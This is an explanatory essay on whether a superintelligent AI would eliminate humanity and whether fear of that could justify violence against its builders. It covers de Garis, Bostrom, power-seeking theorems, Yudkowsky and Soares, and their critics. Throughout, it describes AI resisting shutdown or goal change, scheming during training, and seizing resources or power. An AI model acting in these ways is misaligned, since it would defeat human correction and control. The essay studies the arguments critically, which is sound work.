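# Whether Superintelligent Machines Would Eliminate Humanity, and Whether Fear of It Could Justify War Against Their Builders

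## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a machine far more intelligent than people might decide to wipe out humanity. A smaller number also argue that fear of such a machine could lead people to attack its builders. The best-known version of this second argument comes from the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who predicted that what he called the "artilect war" would kill billions of people in the second half of the 21st century.

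Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them. An artilect, de Garis's contraction of "artificial intellect", is a machine vastly more intelligent than a human, and he usually means trillions of trillions of times more. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers, or humanity as a whole, would reject. An AI can be misaligned without being very intelligent. A shopping program that pushes faulty goods because they earn the highest commission is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten humanity's survival.

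Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, which people could survive, conceivably in some comfort. Extinction is the death of everyone. Even if machines end up in charge, it therefore does not follow that they will kill anyone.

This report also distinguishes pre-emptive attacks from preventive ones. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that the striker believes is imminent, as when an air force bombs enemy planes that are fuelling for a raid. A preventive attack targets a danger that the striker expects to grow, as when a state bombs a laboratory because of what it may build in ten years. Lawyers and moral philosophers treat the two quite differently, so it matters which kind an attack on AI developers would be.

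The idea of fighting machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter signed "Cellarius", the pen name of the English writer Samuel Butler. *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kingdom of life, which people were improving much faster than nature improves animals, and concluded that humanity was making its own successor. Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine of every kind. Yet the fate he described was disempowerment rather than extinction. The machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and would treat them well, because machines need people to build, feed and mend them. Butler saw that this protection would end if machines ever came to reproduce without help, though he thought that day was remote. He also saw that people could wait too long to fight, and that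 if they already found the war impossible, they had already lost it. Christchurch City Libraries, in *Samuel Butler*, class the letter as satire, and it would be a mistake to read its call to arms as policy, but later writers made much the same case in earnest.

### De Garis's artilect war

De Garis, an Australian born in 1947, spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains, first in Japan and then in Belgium, the United States and China. His method was to breed thousands of small networks of simulated neurons, using a computer procedure modelled on natural selection, and then wire the successful ones together. The brain he worked on in Japan was meant to control a robot kitten. He thought such work would lead to artilects if others continued it for some decades.

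De Garis reasoned most carefully about the machine itself in an early account, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). He accepted that engineers would build clever machines that stay obedient, but he worried about a machine that rewrites itself by trying out random changes and keeping those that succeed. Such a machine can use its higher standards to judge changes to its lower parts, but when it alters its highest standards, it has nothing left to judge the change by. De Garis suspected that survival would become the measure of success by default, as it is in biology. Artilects would then multiply, the newer ones might refuse to let the older ones switch them off, and materials would run short. By that time random changes might have removed whatever sympathy for people the designers had put in, and the artilects might relieve the shortage by getting rid of the "hungriest" of the inferior species.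 He expected no protection from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, because Asimov's robots do not rewrite themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of the Human Race*, a later journal article that discusses his forecast, makes the similar point that a rule such as "do not kill" might not outlast a long series of self-updates.

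De Garis's later versions put less weight on the shortage and more on contempt. In *The Artilect War*, the draft of a book published in 2005, de Garis (2001) compared an artilect's view of people with a person's view of a mosquito. No 20th-century laboratory could match the engineering of a mosquito, but people swat mosquitoes anyway because they are pests. He told the journalist Bruno Bayley that artilects might even cause human extinction by accident, if they found that oxygen damaged their circuits and removed it from the air. A need for resources, a dislike of pests and indifference are different motives, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. De Garis's premise is that nobody could be certain beforehand how artilects would treat people. He did not claim to know which of these motives they would have, if any, and he allowed that they might respect people as their parents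 or leave for the stars.

De Garis gives the fullest short statement of the forecast in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, which shares its title with his book. He expects humanity to divide over whether to build artilects. The Cosmists (from "cosmos") want to build them. They see the work as a scientist's religion and the next step in evolution, and they accept that humanity may die as a result. The Terrans (from "terra", the earth) want nobody to build artilects, because they believe no other policy keeps the risk at zero. The Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans consider them enemies too, because an advanced cyborg would seem to them much like an artilect.

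On this account, persuasion would not stop the Cosmists, because their work would be too profitable and rival countries would be too afraid of falling behind. Household robots and other brain-like products would become the world's largest industry. The defence ministries of the United States and China would each pay for smarter robot soldiers to keep the other from getting ahead.

The Terrans would lose a war against artilects, so they have to fight before artilects exist, while they have only people to defeat. Every improvement in the machines brings that deadline closer. The Terrans reckon that killing a few million Cosmists is justified to save billions of people, and they prepare a first strike. The Cosmists can follow this reasoning too, so they arm themselves, which gives the Terrans another reason to hurry. The Terran strike would be preventive in the sense defined above, since no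 Cosmist is about to attack anyone. If Cosmists saw Terran forces assembling and struck first, their strike would be pre-emptive.

In 2008 de Garis also sketched the order of events. As the gap between robots and people narrows, political parties form around the three positions. Assassinations of company heads, arson at robot factories and sabotage follow. The Terrans then seize the world government, which he expected to exist by the middle of the century, and use it to purge millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists strike back at once. This is a civil war within one world state, unlike an attack by one country on another's laboratories. It also requires a world government, which in 1989 he had thought unlikely to arrive in time.

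In the 1990 paper he suggested solving the problem by sending the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build artilects at their own risk, but he conceded that the artilects might come back. By 2001 he was lying awake over the problem and had found no realistic solution. He described himself as publicly a Terran, because he was raising the alarm, but privately a Cosmist, because he thought it would be a "cosmic tragedy" if humanity never built an artilect. He kept building brains because he thought the dangerous stage was still decades away.

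### Checking the numbers

De Garis bases the word "godlike" on a comparison of processing speeds. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at up to 10 bits a second, so the brain processes up to about 10¹⁶ bits a second. He imagines a hand-held machine of about 10²⁴ atoms that stores one bit on each atom and can switch each bit in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second). He gives its speed as roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ times the brain's. His inputs multiply to 10³⁹, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. His figures for bigger machines are less consistent. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, put an asteroid-sized artilect at 10⁵⁵ bits a second, although the atom count and switching speed he quoted there give 10⁵¹. In 2008 he put it at 10⁵².

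The figure of 10⁴⁰ is an upper limit for an imaginary device, and heat alone puts it far beyond ordinary computers. Erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A computer that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would therefore give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts or more, over a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis told his interviewer, Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, that a solid block of circuitry produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a large one would melt or explode. His remedy was reversible computing, which erases no information and so avoids this minimum heat. Nobody has built a reversible computer close to the required scale, and the one-bit-per-atom memory he expected by about 2020 did not arrive either.

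Even if somebody built the device, its speed would not show how intelligent it was. A machine can flip bits 10⁴⁰ times a second while computing nothing of interest. De Garis conceded in the 2001 essay that speed and size are only prerequisites for intelligence, and in 2008 he wrote that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ but still far from intelligent by human standards.

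Making a machine many times faster also doesn't make it that many times more capable. In many planning problems, the number of possible plans doubles with every extra choice. A machine that checks the plans one by one, and runs 10²⁴ times faster than its predecessor, can handle only about 80 more choices in the same time, because 2⁸⁰ is roughly 10²⁴. Cleverer methods do much better, but that improvement comes from the methods rather than from speed.

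De Garis expected neuroscience to supply the methods. The physicist Roger Penrose doubts that computation alone can produce a conscious mind. De Garis replied to such critics that nature already assembles intelligent beings out of molecules, so scientists can learn to do it. This is a good reason to think that people could build something as intelligent as a person, but it isn't evidence that they could build a machine trillions of times as intelligent. No accepted scale of intelligence defines what "trillions of times as intelligent" would mean.

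The figures have no bearing on a machine's goals, so the fear of extermination has to rest on some other argument. The same hardware can run a program that designs vaccines or one that designs nerve gas, and a faster chip speeds up either one.

The billions of deaths come from a graph. De Garis plotted the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and extended the curve to the late 21st century. A rough reconstruction bears out his arithmetic. If the toll rose from 1 million around 1810 to 75 million around 1940, it doubled about every 21 years, and by 2080 it would stand near 8 billion. But three wars are too few to establish a trend, and he left out awkward cases such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, to which historians commonly attribute 20 million deaths or more in the middle of the 19th century. The same curve puts a major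 war in the year 2000 at over 500 million dead. No war since 1945 has killed as many people as the First World War. (His total for political killing in the whole 20th century also rose, from 200 million in 2001 to 300 million in 2008, without explanation.)

Even if the curve were sound, it would give only the size of a war, not its likelihood. De Garis expects any major war late in this century to kill billions, so the number does not depend on artilects. It also fits badly with the Terran argument that a few million deaths would save billions of lives, since he forecasts that the war itself would kill billions. In the 2001 draft he drew the bleak conclusion that humanity would come close to destroying itself to avoid the risk of destruction.

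His evidence that people will divide evenly is no better. He used to end his lectures by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. He expected about one in ten to say yes, but he reports that the yes vote usually fell between 40 and 60 percent. People who come to a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample of the public, they voted straight after hearing him, and he gives no head counts. He adds that most people feel torn on the question, as he does, which fits poorly with his prediction of a war between two murderous camps. Finding out whether societies are splitting along this line would require evidence from opinion polls and political history.

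### Criticism and reply

Kris Notaro (2014), in *Transhumanism*, denied that the war is inevitable. Computers were nowhere near consciousness, he argued, and he believed a leap to superintelligence would produce a compassionate intelligence. He added that people already alter their brains with caffeine and antidepressants, so most of them may come to regard gene therapy or a wireless link to a computer as normal. The Consciousness objection fails because a machine can do harm without being conscious, and he gave no argument for expecting compassion. His point about enhancement is stronger, because the war would happen only if cyborgs revolted Terrans enough to make them kill, and de Garis mostly assumes that revulsion rather than showing it.

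De Garis had answered the enhancement argument thirteen years earlier, in the draft of his book. He wrote that merging with machines would keep the peace only if everybody merged at the same rate, and that this will not happen. He asked the reader to imagine a mother who adds to her baby's brain a piece of matter, the size of a grain of sugar, that computes at the atomic scale. The child would spend about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts. A Terran would think the mother had killed her baby and replaced it with an artilect, and because such a child looks human, anyone could come under suspicion. This is a fair answer to people who expect all of humanity to change together. But it does not show that the people left behind would start a war, and it relies on the same speed figures, which do not measure thought.

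Other critics dismissed these ideas altogether. Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, called arguments for a machine takeover "silly" and was surprised that educated people believed them. When Nason told de Garis that some researchers would leave such speculation to science fiction writers, de Garis pointed to the foresight of H. G. Wells and Jules Verne, and called intelligent people who lack vision "competent dullards". His reply answers the dismissal but gives no reason to think a war more or less likely. His own confidence also varied. In the 2008 paper he wrote in one place that the war will kill billions and in another only that it may happen.

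### The argument in seven steps

The argument does not need the trillions. A machine that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks would be alarming enough, whatever its speed in bits. With superintelligence in place of artilects, and developers in place of Cosmists, it runs as follows:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. It might choose to eliminate humanity.
3. It could succeed.
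4. Some people will build it anyway.
5. The chance to stop them will pass.
6. So others will threaten or use force against the builders while they still can.
7. They would be right to.

De Garis supports step 1 with a great deal of physics and develops a whole ideology for step 4, but he barely develops step 3. He repeatedly says that extermination would be easy for an artilect but never describes how an artilect would do it.

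Step 6 is a prediction about human behaviour, and step 7 is a moral claim. Either could be true without the other. People act on what they believe, so a war could break out over a machine that was never going to hurt anyone, if enough people with weapons were convinced of steps 2 to 5. Step 6 would then be true, and the war would be a catastrophic mistake. The danger could also be real without anyone fighting, because governments doubted it, feared retaliation or reached an agreement. Even if the first five steps were all true, step 7 would need further support, since it depends on whether force would work, whom it would kill and what else people could have tried.

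De Garis asserted step 6 but not step 7. He wrote that the Terrans would consider the killing justified, and he argued their case forcefully, but he argued the Cosmist case just as forcefully and admitted that he sympathized more with the Cosmists. He himself called for an early public debate, so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if most people wanted to.

Fear of a rival state could also lead to step 6. A state might attack a rival's AI project because it expects the machine to obey, and expects the rival to use it to dominate everyone else. A government with this fear could reject steps 2 and 3 entirely and still attack. De Garis's account of the American and Chinese defence ministries could have supported this argument, but he used it to explain why work on the machines would continue.

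## Why might a very intelligent machine have goals that leave no room for humans?

A machine could come to eliminate humanity by three routes. On the route of contempt, it thinks people worthless and gets rid of them for that reason, as de Garis feared when he wrote of "grossly inferior pests". On the route of indifference, the machine is busy with some other aim, and people die because its work uses up or alters things they need. On the route of pre-emption, it removes people because they might switch it off or build a competitor. (The word only labels the machine's motive here. By the earlier definitions most such killing would be preventive, since the machine would be acting on what people might do later.)

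Later writers rely on indifference and pre-emption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives both reasons in a one-line footnote, where he notes that people may be a threat to the machine and are certainly a physical resource. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AIs might kill everyone deliberately, for instance to stop people from making powerful rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that make no provision for human survival. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to the development of superintelligence. The best-known statement of indifference comes from MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes his remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made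 of atoms which it can use for something else".

The main arguments no longer rely on machines feeling contempt for humans, because that assumes too much. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, and borrows an example from Yudkowsky: old science fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find a human attractive. Contempt for inferiors may be another human motive wrongly read into machines. It is an attitude of social animals that care about rank, and skill at solving problems doesn't produce it. An argument from contempt has to explain how the machine acquired the feeling, whereas indifference requires only that the machine lack concern for humans. Even de Garis's mosquito comparison works without contempt, since people swat mosquitoes to avoid being bitten, and drain marshes to get farmland. A machine trained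 on human writing might still pick up contempt, but none of the main arguments depends on it.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named and defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His examples include a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi and another that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

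His argument starts from a definition of intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A planner needs some standard for ranking plans, but it can search for a good plan in the same way whatever the standard is. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score in a chess program, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be very intelligent and still pursue a goal as pointless as counting sand. He first cites David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Even if moral truths exist and motivate anyone who fully understands them,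 a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. It would be just as dangerous as a machine that understood them and didn't care.

Bostrom says "more or less" because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and strongly wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions still allow many dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals.

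The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely a superintelligence is to be hostile or indifferent. It allows for one that cares about human welfare as well as one that counts sand. Bostrom thinks one that calculates pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that cares about human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering. Notaro expected a leap to superintelligence to bring compassion with it, but if the thesis is right, greater intelligence alone is no reason to expect that.

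### Why different goals lead to the same needs

Even if a superintelligence could want almost anything, the thesis of instrumental convergence offers a partial way to predict what it would do. Bostrom credits Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea. Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that most people have good reason to file tax returns but no drive to do it. In his version, some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

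He discusses five such things, and the pi calculator has a reason to want every one of them:

- **Survival.** If people switch the machine off, it calculates no more digits. It has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence.
- **An unchanged goal.** If people alter its goal to growing tomatoes, it will calculate fewer digits in future. By its present goal, that change is a loss. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, because a program can copy itself, and any copy that keeps the goal will do the work.
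- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning finds more digits.
- **Better technology.** More efficient machinery gets more digits out of the same materials.
- **Resources.** More matter and energy mean more computers.

The claim about resources is the hardest to defend, because people often stop when they have enough. Bostrom answers that a machine with a modest goal may still seek far more resources than the goal seems to require. Suppose its goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips, and it is almost certain that it has done so. It can still use more resources to check the count, and then to verify that the check was sound. Each test adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine gives up nothing to get more resources and has nothing better to do, it keeps going. A machine whose goal concerns only one small region of space could likewise use distant matter to build better defences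 around it. Heavily discounting the future would not necessarily stop the expansion either. Such a machine would put little value today on a star it reaches in a hundred million years, but it would discount the resources needed to launch a probe then just as heavily.

Both remaining routes to elimination, pre-emption and indifference, follow from this list. People who might switch the machine off or rewrite its goal are obstacles to its survival and to keeping that goal unchanged, so it has a motive to act against them first. The need for resources leads to elimination through indifference, since the Earth's surface is the nearest supply of matter and people live on it. This need also weakens de Garis's hope that artilects would leave for the stars and ignore humanity. Bostrom expects a machine to expand outwards in a sphere centred on its home planet, so it would probably use that planet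 first.

A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi may treat people well while they are strong and useful, because that is the best way to get more digits. Bostrom writes that its behaviour will change at once if it later expects more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating. Good behaviour in tests of a weak machine would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

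Bostrom acknowledges that gathering materials may not be worthwhile for a machine that has no easy way to do it. He mostly has in mind a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he concedes that competition among several would complicate the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points to a gap in the definition itself, where Bostrom moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Critics strongly challenge that inference. It is safest for a machine like the pi calculator, which has one goal and nothing to weigh against it.

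### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this reasoning mathematically. It uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper identifies which actions are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

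A small example shows the main idea. An agent can either shut down or go on to a junction, where it can choose any of three other end states. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters, and only its long-run average reward counts. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest. Shutdown is therefore best in one case in four, and in the other three the optimal policy is to go on. With *n* other end states, shutdown is best in one case in *n* + 1, so with 99 it is best in one case in a hundred.

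This agent avoids shutdown because the highest reward usually lies in a state it can't reach after shutting down. It doesn't fear death or get any reward just for existing.

The theorem doesn't require random draws. Any four different rewards, say 5, 3, 2 and 1, can be distributed over the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in six of those, and another state gets it in the remaining 18. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns every distribution that makes shutdown best into one that makes A best. Distributions that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour A, and those that favour B or C add to the majority for going on. Turner and colleagues prove the general version for cases in which one set of options "contains a copy" of another, which means that relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger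 one. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, V\* is the largest total reward it can collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for already being there. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward that state happens to offer. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three draws. If it led to 99 end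 states, its power would be 99/100.

An agent that goes on to the junction is therefore seeking power in the paper's sense, even if it has no interest in ruling anyone. But seeking power is not always the best policy. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which the action that leads to more power is a detour and optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The paper applies the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. So for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score, an optimal player avoids immediate death.

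The assumptions are strict:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Its policy is optimal, which real systems rarely achieve.
- Nothing leads out of the shutdown state.
- The options have the symmetry that the swapping argument needs.
- For the main result on shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future.

The last assumption makes a large difference. If the agent in the example cared only about its next state, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing at the junction. If these rewards were drawn independently, shutdown would be better half the time.

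The theorem also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but engineers choose rewards deliberately and can try to reward a machine for accepting shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent machine will seek power. The theorem doesn't deal with killing either, since it covers a single agent choosing among states. Turner and colleagues also suggest that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but this is a conjecture.

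The theorem makes one part of instrumental convergence precise. If all we know about a goal is that an agent will pursue it perfectly and patiently, and shutdown is one of many possible endings, the agent will probably serve that goal best by staying on. How far this applies to real machines depends on how they get their goals.

### Training without choosing the goal

Developers train a network rather than build a machine that perfectly maximizes a reward function they wrote into it. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory of power-seeking from optimal policies to learned ones. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár went further, arguing that an agent whose goal is compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports their result and adds that Turner now argues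 that trained policies don't optimize reward.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, base their case on the same gap between training and goals. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. They try to show that a superintelligence built by present methods probably would have an alien goal, while Bostrom's thesis established at most that it could.

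They begin with the claim that training for success produces something like wanting. In a line quoted by Lawfare, "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want." "Wanting" here means that a system steers towards an outcome and works around obstacles, which doesn't require it to feel anything. Any good chess engine, for example, protects its queen because doing so reliably helps it win. The claim is strongest for long tasks. A project that takes months will run into unforeseen obstacles, so a system that follows a fixed recipe will fail, and training will favour systems that find another way. Companies have a commercial reason to build such systems, because customers will pay for an agent that finishes the job.

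The next claim is that nobody chooses the goals the machine ends up with. Scher and colleagues describe how an automated procedure sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, which together determine how the system behaves. Engineers can't read a goal off the weights or insert one by adjusting them by hand. Scher and colleagues work for the organization that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, so their account is not independent support. De Garis likewise expected artilects bred by artificial evolution to behave in ways too complex to predict.

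Training acts on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. As long as every key soon opens a chest, an agent that values keys scores as well as one that values open chests. Which goal the agent ends up with therefore depends on accidental features of the network and the training procedure.

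This problem differs from rewarding the wrong thing. In another of Thorstad's examples, designers penalized an agent for every dry tomato plant it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Better instructions would have fixed that, but not the problem with the keys, because opening chests was exactly what the designers wanted to reward.

Two goals that agree throughout training can diverge when conditions change, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate well and had children. It gave them a taste for sugar, fat and salt, which in their surroundings led them to calorie-rich food, and a desire for sex, which led to babies. Their descendants invented ice cream, contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. According to SuperSummary's commercial study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the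 book notes that people prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, although the bear fat has more calories. An observer who knew only what selection had rewarded could hardly have predicted any of this. The essay *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* summarises the inference that knowing how training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions of that training.

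Training the machine in more varied conditions would narrow the gap, but the argument is strongest where developers can't close it. While a machine is too weak to overpower anyone, developers can't observe what it would do if it were strong enough. They can simulate such a situation, but a sufficiently clever machine may notice the simulation. Its first real chance to take control would then also be the first real test of its goal. If the goal turned out to be wrong, the machine would have a reason to resist correction, because correction would change the goal it was pursuing.

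The last step in the argument is to infer that a goal that differs from the intended one would leave no room for people. People need breathable air, food and moderate temperatures, and most large uses of the planet's matter and energy wouldn't preserve these by accident. For example, if the machine's industry gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, a rough calculation that ignores changes in clouds and ice suggests the surface would warm by about 50 °C. That would be enough to kill almost everyone, even if the machine didn't intend to harm anyone. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if machines don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

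The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* most convincing about a superintelligence that can do anything any human has ever done, can carry out long-term plans, and has no specific preference for human beings to live and flourish. Critics concentrate on whether training would leave out that preference. *Review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* complains that the book barely justifies its claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned however people train them.

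Even a goal that includes people may not protect them. SuperSummary describes Mink, a fictional AI in the book, whose makers train it to delight its users. Mink can keep people satisfied more efficiently by drugging or confining them than by serving them. Those people are alive, so this is disempowerment rather than extinction. It would become extinction if the machine found something that met its standard of a delighted user and took fewer resources to keep than a human.

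## Does it follow that the machine would choose to eliminate us?

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence could have a goal incompatible with human survival. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending this claim and then relying on a stronger one, that a superintelligence probably would have such a goal.

Instrumental convergence has a similar weakness. Even if someone filled the gap Thorstad found between what would help an agent and what the agent will do, agents might seek only a little power. The argument also depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue things like power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away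 with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true, it doesn't follow that the agents would kill anyone.

### Random goals and trained goals

In the power-seeking theorem's example with four end states, shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 arrangements of the rewards, or one in four. But training makes some arrangements more likely than others. If it makes each of those 6 nine times as likely as each of the other 18, the odds become 54 to 18, and the agent prefers shutdown in three cases out of four. If a company rewards only finished work, training might instead make each of the 6 one-ninth as likely as each of the other 18, and the agent then prefers shutdown in one case in 28.

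With 99 other end states, a ninefold preference for shutdown has much less effect, and shutdown is best in only one case in 12. The number of alternatives therefore still seems to matter. But suppose instead that training raises the reward for shutdown directly. If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and training adds a bonus *b* (also between 0 and 1) to the one for shutdown, the probability that shutdown comes out best against *n* alternatives is

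*b* + (1 − *b*ⁿ⁺¹)/(*n* + 1)

A bonus of 0.5 makes shutdown best 73 percent of the time against three alternatives and 51 percent of the time against 99. In this version, adding alternatives has a limited effect. We can't tell from the theorem which version is closer to real training, because it doesn't model training.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. In the later paper, Thorstad gives the example that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a mugger, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of the numbers favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The comparison is fair but limited, because he had a human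 upbringing and a human brain, and it is disputed whether training pushes a machine away from robbery as firmly.

He also proposes that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this works and the threat is easy to remove, or a clever agent sees that entering Dreamland is equivalent to being shut down. The second possibility is more believable, but it implies that counting states is a poor way to predict what a clever agent will do.

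In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the premise that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires, and asks what Sia would probably do. In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely than the other. He finds three biases in choices with more options and in longer sequences of choices: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping its present desires.

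The last of these supports Bostrom. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires and then certainly take the first prize. Keeping its desires is better if either of the two outcomes it could then choose is better than the one outcome that follows a change. If the values of the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of this is two in three.

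Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. For instance, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. Roulette opens up more later choices, so random desires tend to favour it. He also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

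His findings depend on letting Sia care about its own acts as well as their outcomes. For example, a Sia that loves calculating pi might dislike stopping to conquer the Earth. Such an agent is possible, but developers mostly train systems to produce outcomes, and the older reasoning about options regains some of its force for an agent that cares only about outcomes.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of that reasoning. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about, and proves that agents with random goals tend to prefer more power in several such senses. But often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more useful power without knowing its goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another option lets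 it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, with the rest at one sixth each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, while an agent that is happy with only one should take the second.

This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would then do better to take that power, unless it already expects a good result without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. Tarsney adds that in a crowded world, where even the strongest agent can't hope to dominate, convergence may be of very little use for predicting what agents will do. So the argument depends heavily on how easily a superintelligence could gain near-absolute power.

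### Counting bad goals

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has examined whether training might produce a "schemer", a system that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to score well in training, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal, so there are "more" possible schemers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the version that bears on extinction. On this version, only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so we should expect training to produce some other goal unless we have a good reason to think it aims for one of these.

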